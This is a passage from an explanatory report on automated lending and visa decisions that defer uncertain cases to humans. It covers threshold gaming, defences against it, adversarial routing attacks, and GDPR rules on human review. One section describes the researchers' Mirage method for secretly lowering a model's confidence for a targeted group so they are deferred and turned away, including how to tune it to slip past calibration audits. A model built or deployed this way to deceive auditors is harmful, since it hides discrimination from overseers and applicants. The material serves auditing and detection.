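The Department of Justice made a similar allegation against Quicken Loans. The WBK Firm's *FCA Mortgage Fraud Action Survives Mortgage Lender’s Motion to Dismiss* describes a ruling in what appears to be the same case. The court let several other claims proceed but rejected the one about manipulated data, for which the government had offered only one loan as evidence. In that loan, the underwriter had waited until the borrower's payday to check her assets. The money was presumably in her account by then, so the figure may have been accurate, even if the timing favored approval.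 Showing a pattern would have required many such files and an estimate of how often underwriters timed checks this way when it made no difference to approval.

### How to test for gaming

An organisation should start by logging every attempt, including the time, the person who made the entry, the old and new values, any supporting document and the resulting route. It should link attempts by the same applicant, including online quotes and withdrawn and resubmitted applications. If such records already exist, the organisation should analyse them before announcing the audit, because staff who know about the log may behave differently.

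The next step is to look for bunching, which means unusually many cases just past a threshold and unusually few just before it. Suppose the lender has about 100 applications at each percentage point between 75% and 85%, except for 60 at 79% and 140 at 80%. Without gaming, the 200 applications at those two scores should split roughly evenly. Chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in a million times. With only 20 applications, chance would produce an equally uneven split of 6 and 14, or a more uneven one, about 12% of the time.

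Even strong evidence of bunching does not show who cheated. Here about 40 of the 140 applications at 80% seem to have moved up, and the other 100 belong there. If the lender penalised everyone at that score, most of them would be honest.

Testing for bunching and checking the log can identify different people. An officer who finds the threshold by trial and error leaves repeated attempts in the log, and the first scores will look normal even if the final ones bunch. Berg and colleagues found no bunching in first ratings. Someone who already knows the threshold can enter a passing figure straight away, which leaves no repeated attempts in the log but makes the first scores bunch too. A bunching test can also miss changes that a log would record. On the mortgage data, the test gave only a borderline result, with a t-statistic of 1.5 where 1.96 is the usual standard, although the first and final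 entries showed that some cases had moved from one side of the threshold to the other.

The lender should then compare outcomes, but simply comparing default rates on either side of a deferral threshold is misleading. In the mortgage study, after the bank extended review in May 2009, 4.4% of loans just on the unreviewed side defaulted within two years, compared with 2.5% just on the reviewed side, among loans for 90% to 100% of the property's value. Risk managers had turned down many of the worst applications on the reviewed side, so the gap is not by itself evidence of gaming. Berg's *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (2015), the published version of the study, attributes a fall of more than 50% in default rates to their involvement.

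A fairer comparison uses only cases on the same side of the threshold. The lender can compare automatically approved loans that reached a score of 80% or 81% after an edit with those that had that score from the start. It would need about 900 loans in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference between default rates of 8% and 12%. A small lender could wait years for that many. It could instead check 100 edited files and 100 unedited ones against payslips and bank statements it already holds, and count the errors that favour the applicant in each set.

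Finally, the lender should check whether the excess moves with the threshold. If it raises the threshold from 80% to 82%, gaming should produce a new excess at 82%, and the one at 80% should fade. An excess that stays at 80% has some other cause. Most organisations have changed a threshold at some point, so they can often run this test on old data.

### Innocent causes that look the same

| Innocent cause | Why it resembles gaming | How to tell the difference |
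|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | Many buyers ask to borrow exactly 100% of a home's price | The cluster existed before the threshold did, and stays when it moves |
| Honest corrections | A bad result prompts someone to check for mistakes | Documents support the new figures, and some corrections lower the score |
| Real changes | An applicant pays off a card or asks to borrow less | The card balance or loan amount really is lower |
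| Another rule at the same point | A cheaper interest rate also starts at a score of 80% | The cluster stays if only the deferral threshold moves |

In the mortgage study, the bank at first sent only loans above 100% of the property's value to a risk manager. Berg avoided using this round-number threshold for the main comparison because people who ask for more than 100% probably differ from those who ask for exactly 100%. Applicants can also change the ratio easily. A couple who want €201,000 for a €200,000 flat could avoid review by using €1,000 of savings. They would be responding to the threshold, but the bank would have no reason to object because they would owe less. Berg also checked with the bank's staff that they didn't use the same thresholds for anything else, such as setting prices.

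Honest corrections are harder to rule out, because people check bad results more carefully than good ones. The lender could ask staff to recheck a random sample of files that passed at the first attempt. If they find as many mistakes there as in the files that failed, the original errors were probably ordinary ones. But the lender would also learn that it normally corrects only the errors that hurt applicants.

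### Looking for gaming outside lending

The same tests would work for other kinds of decision, though the signs would differ. An insurer that automatically pays claims under £1,000 could look for an unusual number of claims at £990, or for one accident reported as two smaller claims. A health insurer could check whether clinics change a patient's diagnosis code after a request for prior authorisation (approval before treatment) goes to a reviewer. A tax authority that reviews deductions above a limit could look for claims just under it, and for returns that people amend after seeing a warning.

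In customer service, people may misstate their problem to reach a person. A customer with a billing problem might tell a chatbot that he wants to close his account because he has learned that this gets him transferred. The company could check how often customers who say this ask about closing their accounts once they reach a person. If the chatbot offers no other way to reach one, the sensible response is to add it.

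An online clinic needs to review changed answers quickly as well as in a yearly audit. If a patient answers "yes" to chest pain, learns that a doctor must call him, and changes the answer to "no", he may have misread the question or may want to avoid the delay. The clinic can't tell which from the form, and he may be about to receive a drug that is unsafe for him. A doctor should see both answers before the clinic sends anything.

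### Who moved the case, and whom it helped

If a lender finds signs of gaming, it can compare applications that customers submitted online with those that staff entered. Bunching only in the staff-entered applications suggests that staff are responsible. The lender can then check whether a few staff account for most of the bunching and whether it increases before bonuses are due. Manipulation was so common at the European bank that removing a few dishonest officers would not have solved the problem.

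Berg and colleagues also found that officers made more attempts on larger loans, which earned them larger fees. Loans of about €20,700 had roughly 12% more attempts than loans of €10,000. Applicants for small loans were therefore less likely to have an officer who kept trying.

Staff edits could also create a gap between groups. Suppose the software initially sends 100 applicants from each group to an underwriter. Staff then edit the files until 20 applicants from group A pass automatically, but only 8 from group B. The final records show 80 deferrals in group A and 92 in group B, so the model looks like the cause of the gap. To find the real cause, the lender has to compare deferral rates for first and final attempts.

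## Making the threshold harder to game

A lender that finds bunching just above its 80% threshold can send a wider range of scores to an underwriter, make the threshold partly random, check some automatic approvals, ask for proof of the figures that are easiest to change, or keep the threshold secret. Each defence makes gaming less worthwhile but also burdens applicants who have done nothing wrong.

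### Sending a wider range of cases to a person

Alkarmi, Huang and Liu's model of deferral shows how a wider review band can stop gaming. Applicants' true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and everyone at 0 or above is qualified. Applicants can raise the score the system sees, but not their real qualification. They gain 1 from automatic approval and lose d² ÷ K² by raising the score by d, so no one would raise it by more than K. The decision-maker loses 1 for each wrong decision and c for each deferral. It announces that it will defer every score between −T and T, and applicants then choose whether and how far to raise their scores.

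If K is 1 and c is 0.2, the best choice of T is 1. Each row of this table covers a quarter of all applicants.

| True score | No deferral | Deferral between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | Refused | Refused |
| −1 to 0 (unqualified) | Raise their score to 0 and get approved | Can't afford to reach 1, so go to review |
| 0 to 1 (qualified) | Approved at no cost | Raise their score to 1 and get approved |
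| 1 to 2 (qualified) | Approved at no cost | Approved at no cost |

Without deferral, the decision-maker wrongly approves a quarter of all applicants, so its average loss is 0.25. With deferral, no unqualified applicant is approved, and the only loss comes from reviewing a quarter of the cases, which is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. More generally, Alkarmi and colleagues show that if c is below 0.5 and K is below 2, the loss falls from K/4 to cK/4.

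These figures leave out the effort of qualified applicants, because the measure of manipulation counts only unqualified ones. A qualified applicant with a true score of x between 0 and 1 now has to put in effort worth (1 − x)² to reach 1, which averages a third of the value of approval. Without deferral, these applicants, who make up half of the qualified, would have been approved with no effort, while the unqualified applicants between −1 and 0 would have put the same total effort into gaming. The wider band therefore shifts all of that effort from unqualified people to qualified ones.

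The higher bar for automatic approval keeps unqualified people out, not the band itself. Review matters only for people who don't reach that bar. The researchers hold the line between approval and refusal at 0. If the decision-maker could move that line, it could approve everyone who shows a score of 1 and refuse everyone else, with no errors and no reviews.

In the model, those people get nothing. The next table shows what could happen if reviewers approved some of them instead. The band still runs from −1 to 1, waiting is assumed to cause no loss, and each mistake by a reviewer counts as a loss of 1.

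| Reviewers approve | Share of applicants reviewed | Average cost to qualified applicants between 0 and 1 | Unqualified people approved, as a share of all applicants | Decision-maker's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25% | 0.33 | 0% | 0.05 |
| 90% of qualified and 10% of unqualified people | 50% | 0.01 | 3% | 0.15 |
| 80% of everyone | 61% | 0.03 | 38% | 0.53 |

With accurate reviewers, most qualified applicants can leave their scores alone and wait for human review. The review queue doubles, but the loss stays below the 0.25 that results without deferral. If reviewers can't tell qualified applicants from unqualified ones, unqualified people raise their scores to get into review, and the wider review band is worse than no band at all. A lender should therefore find out how accurate its underwriters are before it sends them more cases.

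The defence also weakens when gaming is easy. If K is 3, the best band runs from −2 to 2, and half of the unqualified applicants still get approved, compared with all of them without deferral. Those who succeed have to fake much more, so average faking among unqualified applicants rises by a quarter. Once K exceeds 4, deferral makes no difference to the loss. These results come from theory and simulation, so nobody yet knows how real applicants would respond to a wider band.

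### When one group can adjust more cheaply

Some applicants can raise their scores more easily than others, although we have assumed so far that the difficulty is the same for everyone. For example, only some can borrow from family to clear a credit card for a month.

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) models two groups that face the same threshold, one of which can raise its scores more easily. Suppose a lender wants to approve only reliable people, meaning those in either group with a true score of at least 70. To get approved, people in group A would raise their scores by up to 10 points, and people in group B by up to 4. A threshold of 80 would then approve all the reliable people in group A and no one else in that group, but it would reject reliable people in group B with true scores below 76. A threshold of 74 would sort group B correctly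 but approve unreliable people in group A with true scores of at least 64. At 77, the lender would make some of both mistakes.

The researchers prove that any sensible threshold in their model produces this pattern, wrongly accepting only people from the group with lower costs and wrongly rejecting only people from the group with higher costs. The result assumes that everyone knows the rule and responds to it perfectly, and that the lender can't set a separate threshold for each group. With a deferral threshold, the reliable people in group B would go to an underwriter instead of being refused, so the harm to them would depend on how long they waited and what the underwriter decided.

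Hu and colleagues show that the obvious remedy, helping group B with its costs (for instance through free credit coaching), can backfire. In one of their examples, the threshold without a subsidy is 0.398, which classifies everyone in group B correctly but wrongly accepts some of group A. The decision-maker then pays 44% of group B's costs. Because group B can now reach a higher threshold, the decision-maker raises it to 0.546. This shuts out some qualified people in group B and makes others pay more to get in. If acceptance is worth 1, a person in group B who starts at 0.35 spends 0.47 without the subsidy and 0.99 with it. Group A is also worse off, so only the decision-maker gains. The decision-maker could avoid this harm by leaving the threshold at 0.398.

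Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure the cost to honest people directly. Their "social burden" is the average amount that a qualified person would have to spend to be accepted. They prove that when an institution raises its threshold to protect its accuracy against gaming, the social burden always rises. If adjusting costs group B κ times as much as group A, and the two groups are otherwise alike, the gap between their burdens is

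(κ − 1) × group A's burden.

If group B's costs are double group A's, a stricter threshold that raises group A's burden from £20 to £50 also widens the gap between the groups from £20 to £50.

Groups can bear unequal burdens even when gaining a point costs each group the same. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. When the threshold rises, reliable black borrowers are therefore more likely than reliable white borrowers to need extra points to qualify. The scores are real, but Milli and colleagues had to assume how much it costs to gain a point, so the study shows whether the gap in burden widens or narrows, but not how large it is in money.

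One recommendation is to set the threshold between the one chosen without accounting for gaming and the one that is most accurate when people game it, and to raise it gradually as people learn the rule. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) describes a way to build this compromise into training by adding a term that penalises the burden on applicants, though somebody still has to decide how much weight to give that term.

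### Making the threshold partly random

With a fixed threshold of 80%, moving from 79% to 80% brings the whole benefit of avoiding review. If the chance of automatic approval instead rises steadily from zero at 75% to certainty at 85%, each extra point in that range brings only a tenth of the benefit. People then have no reason to fake a point if the trouble of doing so outweighs that tenth.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a simple example in which randomness improves accuracy. Half of the applicants are qualified and half are not, and an unqualified person can pass for a qualified one by giving up the equivalent of half the value of acceptance. Under any rule without randomness, the institution ends up accepting everyone or rejecting everyone, so it is right 50% of the time. If it instead accepts everyone who looks qualified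 and a random half of those who don't, faking gains an applicant nothing on balance, so nobody fakes and accuracy rises to 75%.

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) extends this to more complicated rules. The best random rule is never less accurate than the best fixed one, because an institution can put all the probability on a single rule. It is more accurate if the best fixed rule still makes mistakes and there are two equally good fixed rules that applicants can't game at the same time, so they have to guess which one they will face.

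Under a random rule, honest applicants' outcomes depend partly on luck. In Braverman and Garg's example, half of the unqualified people get in and the other half, who are identical, don't. Braverman and Garg note that the law may forbid such differences. Randomness is easier to defend when it decides only who waits for a reviewer. If the lender has 100 applicants at each percentage point, its gradual rule would send an underwriter about 125 of the 500 applicants between 80% and 85%, all of whom the fixed threshold would have approved at once. About the same number below 80% would skip a review that the fixed threshold would have required.

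The institution will also be tempted to abandon the lottery. Once nobody is faking, it can see who is qualified, and accepting only those people would make its decisions more accurate that day. But if applicants expect this, they will start faking again. Braverman and Garg prove that any random rule that beats the best fixed one creates this temptation. A lender could commit itself to the lottery by letting an outside auditor check the draws. It would also have to keep the same draw for each applicant, because otherwise staff could resubmit a file until it was approved.

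### Checking some of the automatic approvals

Random checks make faking riskier without changing the threshold. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, by Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), treats a check as an extra price on each fake. If p is the chance of detection and Δ is the difference between being accepted and being caught, the total price of a fake is

cost of faking + p × Δ.

In the paper's example, acceptance is worth 1 and being caught is worth −1, so Δ is 2. An applicant gives up 0.3 if she inflates her income, 0.2 if she overstates her assets, and 0.6 if she qualifies honestly by earning a credential.

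| Chance of detection | Price of faking income | Price of faking assets | Price of the honest route | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Fakes her assets |
| 40% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Earns the credential |

A 40% chance of detection is far more than the lender needs, because faking assets stops being worthwhile for the applicant at 20%, and faking income at 15%. Utah's prescription pilot and Canada's visa system both check 10% of routine cases, mainly to test the software. That rate would not deter this applicant unless the consequences of being caught were much worse for her. If checks miss some fakes, the chance of detection is lower than the share of files checked. For example, if checks catch four fakes in five, the lender has to check 25% of files for a 20% chance of detection.

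Once there are enough checks to stop gaming, more checks only harm honest people, because some of them will be wrongly flagged. Suppose a fake is 20 times as likely as an honest application to be flagged when someone checks it. If the lender checks enough to have a 20% chance of detecting a fake, it would wrongly flag 1% of honest applicants. That is about 90 people a year if nearly all of its 8,980 automatic approvals are honest. At a 40% chance of detection, it would wrongly flag about 180, with no extra deterrence. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also show that with enough checks, some qualified people stop applying.

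A lender could instead check fewer files and punish people more harshly. If the penalty for being caught were 3 instead of 1, a 10% chance of detection would be enough to stop the applicant. This is cheaper for the lender but much worse for each honest person it wrongly accuses. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that an institution that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will choose the harshest penalty it can and few checks, whereas society would be better off with more checks and a milder penalty. When an applicant fails a check, the lender should therefore ask for an explanation before it refuses the loan or reports fraud.

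Some gaming will remain even under a good policy. Some people lose little when caught, and deterring them can cost more than the lender loses from their gaming.

### Verifying the figures that are easiest to change

The lender can also direct its checks at particular entries on the form. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's example, checking income heavily while leaving the checking rate for assets at 5% would achieve nothing, because the applicant would fake her assets anyway. The lender has to make every easy way of reaching the threshold unattractive. At the European bank, that would have meant requiring documents for debts and costs as well as for income and assets.

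A lender can calculate how to divide its effort when it has only a few entries to check. The calculation becomes computationally hard when there are many entries, different applicants can fake different combinations of them, and the number of checks is capped. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) adds that a good policy is easier to find when everyone above a threshold is accepted than when applicants compete for a fixed number of places. A lender that approves everyone above 80% would therefore find a good policy more easily than one that approves only its best 500 applicants.

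Verification can help honest applicants as well as burden them. Without it, a lender worried about faked rent payments may stop counting rent, and people with thin credit files would lose the best evidence they have. If the lender can confirm the payments with the landlord or the bank, it can keep counting them.

Some applicants find it harder than others to prove their income. An employee with one job can download a payslip in a minute, whereas a cleaner with five clients may need a letter from each. The lender should use records it can look up itself, with the applicant's permission, and ask for documents only when a figure would change whether the application goes to a person. If an applicant scores 91% with or without her stated savings, the lender has no reason to make her prove them.

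### Keeping the threshold secret

The Home Office and Canada's immigration department both cite fraud as a reason for withholding details of their checks, but such details can leak. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Loan officers don't need a leak if they can edit a file and see the new result. Secrecy therefore works best against people without contacts or inside knowledge, who may also be the people least able to game the system.

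Hiding the rule can also make decisions less accurate. Geary and Gouk describe work by Ghalme and colleagues on the "price of opacity", the accuracy that an institution loses when applicants have to guess its rule. Under certain assumptions, the loss is considerable. If the lender's threshold is 80% but applicants think it is 90%, a reliable person at 78% may not bother to pay off a small debt that would have taken her past the real threshold. Cohen and colleagues studied institutions that reveal only part of the rule, chosen to limit gaming.

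In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, hiding the rate of random checks works no better than publishing it. Applicants respond to the rate they believe is in use, and the model assumes they don't overestimate it. If people do overestimate it, secrecy could deter more of them, but only until they share what they know.

These gains are uncertain, and an applicant who doesn't know why the system deferred her can't correct a wrong record or challenge an unfair rule. EU data protection law also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. But most of the information an applicant needs is of little use for cheating. The lender can tell her that an underwriter will decide, which months of records are missing, what evidence it will accept and how long the decision should take. It can withhold the exact threshold and the choice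 of files for random checks, but it should give the threshold to its auditors and regulators, who can't compare groups without it.

The lender can also publish advice about real improvements, such as paying off a card, because applicants who follow it become safer borrowers. If an entry is easy to fake, it is better to verify it than to hide that it affects the decision.

### Attacks from outside

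People other than applicants may also want to disrupt the routing. An attacker could make small changes to images or other inputs so that the system sends cases to the wrong decision-maker, or sends so many to people that the queue stops moving. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) also describes a financial motive. If a specialist is paid for each case, a partner could steer extra cases to that specialist.

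To make a routing rule more robust, the researchers add a penalty to the usual training objective, which rewards the rule for choosing the best decision-maker. The penalty is based on how much the rule's scores could change if someone altered the input slightly, so the rule learns to give nearly the same answer to nearly identical cases. They tested this on three tasks in which the rule chose among a model and several simulated or automated experts.

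| Task and measure | Training | No attack | General attack | Worst attack aimed at one expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting photographs (accuracy) | Ordinary | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| | Robust | 67.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Predicting house prices (error, lower is better) | Ordinary | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| | Robust | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Finding objects in images (precision score) | Ordinary | 44.4 | 9.7 | 17.4 |
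| | Robust | 43.9 | 39.0 | 39.5 |

Robust training reduced accuracy in the absence of attacks little or not at all on house prices and object detection. On photographs it reduced that accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, or 580 more mistakes in every 10,000 cases. On these figures, robust training would prevent more mistakes than it adds under the general attack only if more than about 15% of cases were attacked. A hospital that expects a few attacks a year might do better to protect the inputs, such as by accepting scans only directly from its own machines. Montreuil and colleagues don't report whether the lost accuracy falls more heavily on some kinds of case, so an organisation that uses the method should compare accuracy across groups before and after.

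The experiments altered only the inputs to the routing rule and didn't test what happens when real reviewers have too much work. If a full queue makes the system lower its confidence threshold automatically, an attacker who floods the queue can get doubtful cases approved without review. Keeping the threshold fixed and letting the queue grow is safer, but honest applicants then wait longer. Limiting how many cases one account can submit and adding a separate queue for urgent cases would reduce the harm from these delays.

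Robust training of this kind also doesn't protect the training data. Someone who can insert false records, or change the labels on real ones, could make the next version of the rule keep cases it should defer. The organisation should record where each training example came from and limit who can alter it. Before it releases a retrained rule, it should test the old and new versions on the same trusted set of past cases and investigate any group or type of case whose deferral rate has changed sharply. This check delays improvements that would help honest applicants, such as a correction for a group the current rule defers too often.

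## Detecting misuse of deferral by the institution itself

The lender also has reasons to change which cases go to people. It might label applicants it doesn't want as uncertain, so that they face weeks of questions instead of a refusal that regulators would count. Or it might have an employee sign off the software's decisions without reading them, so that they pass as human decisions in law. Defences against applicants and attackers don't prevent this, because the lender controls the model, the threshold and the records.

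### Turning people away by calling them uncertain

Suppose a lender wants to avoid lending to 100 applicants who would all repay. If it refuses them, its records show 100 refusals. If it defers them instead and asks each for four more documents, 60 might give up. Underwriters might then approve 25 of the remaining 40 and refuse 15. The records would show only 15 refusals and an approval rate of 63% among decided cases, although 75 of the 100 applicants got no loan.

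Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, showed how to build this into a model. They give no example of a lender that has done it. Their method, called Mirage, starts with an ordinary, well-calibrated model. The lender picks a "region", meaning a set of applicants who share certain features, and trains the model further. Outside the region, training rewards right answers as usual. Inside it, training pulls the model's probabilities towards fixed targets:

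right answer: ε + (1 − ε) ÷ C

each wrong answer: (1 − ε) ÷ C

C is the number of possible answers, and ε sets how far the right answer's target probability is above the others. With two answers and ε at 0.2, the targets are 60% and 40%. The model still gives the right answer, but a confidence threshold of 80% would send everyone in the region to an underwriter.

An audit that checks only accuracy would find nothing wrong. Rabanser and colleagues tested this on several datasets, each with its own targeted region.

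| Task | Targeted cases | Accuracy on them, before and after | Overall calibration error, before and after | Error in the targeted confidence band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the loan be repaid? | Under 35, credit score below 600, home improvement loan (2.2% of cases) | 94%, 94% | 0.9, 2.9 points | 11.4 points |
| High income? | Married people in professional jobs (8.4%) | 76%, 76% | 1.1, 2.3 points | 9.2 points |
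| Age from a photo | White men (22.9%) | 62%, 62% | 6.7, 17.3 points | 32.9 points |
| Type of object | Willow trees (1.0%) | 92%, 92% | 6.6, 18.2 points | 58.5 points |

To measure calibration error, the auditor runs the model on a reference dataset with known answers and sorts the cases into bands by confidence. In each band, the error is the gap between the model's average confidence and the share of cases it got right. The overall error is the average across bands, weighted by the number of cases in each.

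That average can hide a small targeted group. On the loan data it tripled to 2.9 points, which is still within the tolerance of 1 to 3 points that the researchers give as an example. The error in the targeted band was 11.4 points, far outside that tolerance, so their test checks every band separately. Even the band's error understates the error for the targeted applicants. If training worked as intended, the model had about 60% confidence in answers that were right 94% of the time, a gap of 34 points. Other applicants whose cases were doubtful probably fell into the same band and diluted the error.

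A lender could try to escape detection by lowering confidence less. The loan results show what it would give up.

| ε | Target confidence | Accuracy on targeted cases | Error in the targeted band | Overlap with other applicants' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 51% | 2.5 points | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 94% | 11.4 points | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 94% | 7.3 points | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 94% | 4.2 points | 0.49 |

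At an ε of 0.8, the band's error is much smaller, but the targeted applicants' scores overlap heavily with everyone else's, so any threshold that deferred them would also defer many other people. At an ε of zero, the model's predictions no longer track the right answer, and an ordinary accuracy check would reveal the problem. A lender with an 80% threshold would probably choose an ε near 0.5, and an auditor who tolerated errors of up to 8 points would miss the manipulation.

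### What the cryptographic proof adds

Lenders often refuse to hand over a model because it is a trade secret, but a lender that runs the test itself can make up the scores. Rabanser and colleagues solve both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

1. The lender commits to a model, which fixes it cryptographically without showing it to the auditor.
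2. For every case in the reference dataset, the lender proves that the confidence score came from that model.
3. It proves that it sorted the cases into bands and added up the results correctly.
4. The auditor learns only whether the error in every band is below an agreed limit.

Without the calibration test, proving that the lender ran its model correctly would not be enough. The researchers also prove that anyone can change a standard neural network's scores inside a chosen region, and nowhere else, by adding a few components. The doctored network is still a valid model, so it would pass a test that checked only the computation.

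On a laptop, the proof took 0.42 seconds for each loan case, or about an hour for the 9,000 cases in the reference dataset. Each photograph of a face would take an estimated 333 seconds, or about 18 days for all 4,741 photos. A lender that uses a small model on tabular records could run the proofs every quarter. A hospital with a large image model would need a smaller reference dataset or many more computers.

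### What the calibration test can miss

The reference dataset has to include the people the lender targeted. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of them, the test became steadily worse at detecting the attack. A dataset of 500 typical loan applicants would contain only about 11 from the targeted group, and a lender that supplies the data can leave that group out altogether. Data that the auditor collects is harder to manipulate but more expensive, and someone has to establish the right answer for each case.

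An honest lender can also fail the test. In the running example, the model's confidence was 75% on group B cases that it got right 90% of the time, though nobody had intended this. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat a failure as a reason to investigate, and a good first step is to check earlier versions of the model. If an older version was equally accurate on the same applicants but confident about them, the lender will struggle to give an innocent explanation for the drop in confidence. The training code may also contain a rule that singles those applicants out. Without such evidence, the auditor can still require recalibration, and the lender may have to justify the effect under indirect discrimination law, regardless of intent.

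The proof also covers only the model the lender committed to. The auditor needs separate evidence that the lender uses that model on real applicants, such as the same kind of proof for a random sample of live decisions. A lender could also avoid the test by leaving the model unchanged and adding a line of code that sends applicants from certain postcodes to human review.

### When the law counts a decision as automated

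Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to some decisions made by software alone. The right covers decisions with legal effects, such as a refused visa, or similarly significant effects, such as a refused loan. European regulators read it as a ban that applies even if nobody objects, according to Mireille Hildebrandt's 2022 review for Jotwell. The exceptions are automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In most of these cases, the organisation must still let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the result.

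These duties apply only when the decision is *solely* automated, because Article 22 does not cover decisions in which a person takes a real part. An organisation that wants to avoid them therefore has a reason to add a person to the process and to spend as little as possible on that person's time.

*Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) describes five complications that arise when a decision has several stages. The most important one for deferral is that a process can have adequate human input overall but none for some of the people it affects. Suppose a bank employee signs off 1,000 refusals, spending ten minutes on each of the 500 that the model marked as low confidence and ten seconds on each of the 500 it marked as high confidence. The average is just over five minutes, which looks like a proper review, even though the software made the decision for the 500 people whose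 cases got ten seconds.

The lender's system decides 92% of applications from group A and 70% of those from group B, and underwriters decide the rest. The lender can't count the underwriters' work as human involvement in the automated decisions, so Article 22 protects a larger share of group A. If an underwriter wrongly refuses an applicant in group B, that applicant may have no right under Article 22 to contest the refusal, because a person made the decision.

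It can also be hard to tell which step was the decision. Suppose a score leads to a deferral, and the deferral leads to a request for documents that the applicant can't supply. The decision could be the score, the deferral or the underwriter's final letter, which is the only one of the three with a person's name on it.

It is also unclear whether the rule requires an actual effect or only a possible one. A system that approves or refuses loans could seriously affect every applicant, but someone it approves in a minute has little to complain about. If only actual effects counted, the lender would not know whether the rule covered a case until after deciding it. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, points out that the EU's separate law on police data refers to "adverse" effects and the GDPR does not, which suggests that under the GDPR good outcomes such as automatic approvals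 count too. This matters for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system, where software can approve travellers but only an official can refuse them.

Automation early in a process can also rule out outcomes before a person gets involved. If software discards 900 of 1,000 job applications, those 900 applicants don't benefit from how carefully a recruiter reads the rest.

Finally, looking only at the last step can hide how much earlier steps shaped the decision. From 2015 to 2020, the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers examined those rated higher-risk more closely. When campaigners challenged the tool, the department said it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", according to Palmiotto. Canada's immigration department could describe its visa triage in almost the same words. The Home Office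 agreed to stop using its tool before a court heard the case, so no judge ruled on that defence.

Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators can produce clear, fair and consistent answers for many realistic systems. An organisation that designs its process around the law can choose whichever reading suits it until someone sues.

### Reviews in name only

Regulators don't accept a signature as proof of human involvement. Official European guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result and to consider all the relevant data. According to Palmiotto, national authorities and courts test this by asking whether the reviewer considered anything besides the software's output, and by examining training, reporting lines, chains of approval and internal policies. A reviewer who needs a manager's permission to disagree with the software, but not to agree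 with it, has limited authority to change the result.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores to banks, and a bank had refused someone credit because of one. The agency could say it only supplied a number, and the bank could say its staff made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the score played a "determining role" in whether the person got credit. The ruling partly settles where a decision takes place when two organisations share the work.

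The ruling is harder to apply to deferral. Palmiotto calls *SCHUFA* a clear-cut case because the evidence showed that the bank had little discretion. If a lender's underwriters approve 60% of deferred applicants after reading their files, the deferral probably doesn't determine the outcome. If they refuse 97% because they treat deferral as a reason to refuse, a court could well decide that the deferral does determine the outcome. The lender's approval figures would then be the most important evidence.

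Even real human involvement in a decision doesn't remove an organisation's other data protection duties. *What if Article 22 doesn't apply to our processing?*, by the UK's data regulator, the ICO, says that the organisation must still have a lawful basis for using people's data, treat them fairly and give them access to what it holds about them. People can also object to some kinds of profiling.

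### Changes to the law in the UK and the EU

The UK has since relaxed its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. Organisations can now let software make most significant decisions alone if they tell people, hear their objections and give them a way to reach a human and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so signing off a decision without reading it should not count.

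A UK lender therefore has less reason than before to fake a review, because it can usually automate the decision openly. But it still saves money by avoiding the safeguards, and people can disagree about what counts as "meaningful".

In the EU, Article 22 is still in force unchanged, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The most important change would let a lender, for example, rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision just as well. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in jobs, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

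National governments objected to part of this. A draft from early 2026 appeared to drop the Commission's restructuring of the article, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), again described Article 22 as a right not to face such decisions but kept the looser reading of the contract exception. Germany and seven other countries then asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*, and governments agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A lender planning to rely on the exception should check the October text, since the drafts had changed repeatedly.

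White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) summarises the Parliament's joint draft report, which largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier committee draft proposed. Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy alone, according to noyb's *Ranking*.

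If the looser exception becomes law, EU lenders would have less need for nominal reviewers. More applicants would get a decision with no person involved, but they would at least know that no one was involved and could ask for a person.

### New York's hiring law

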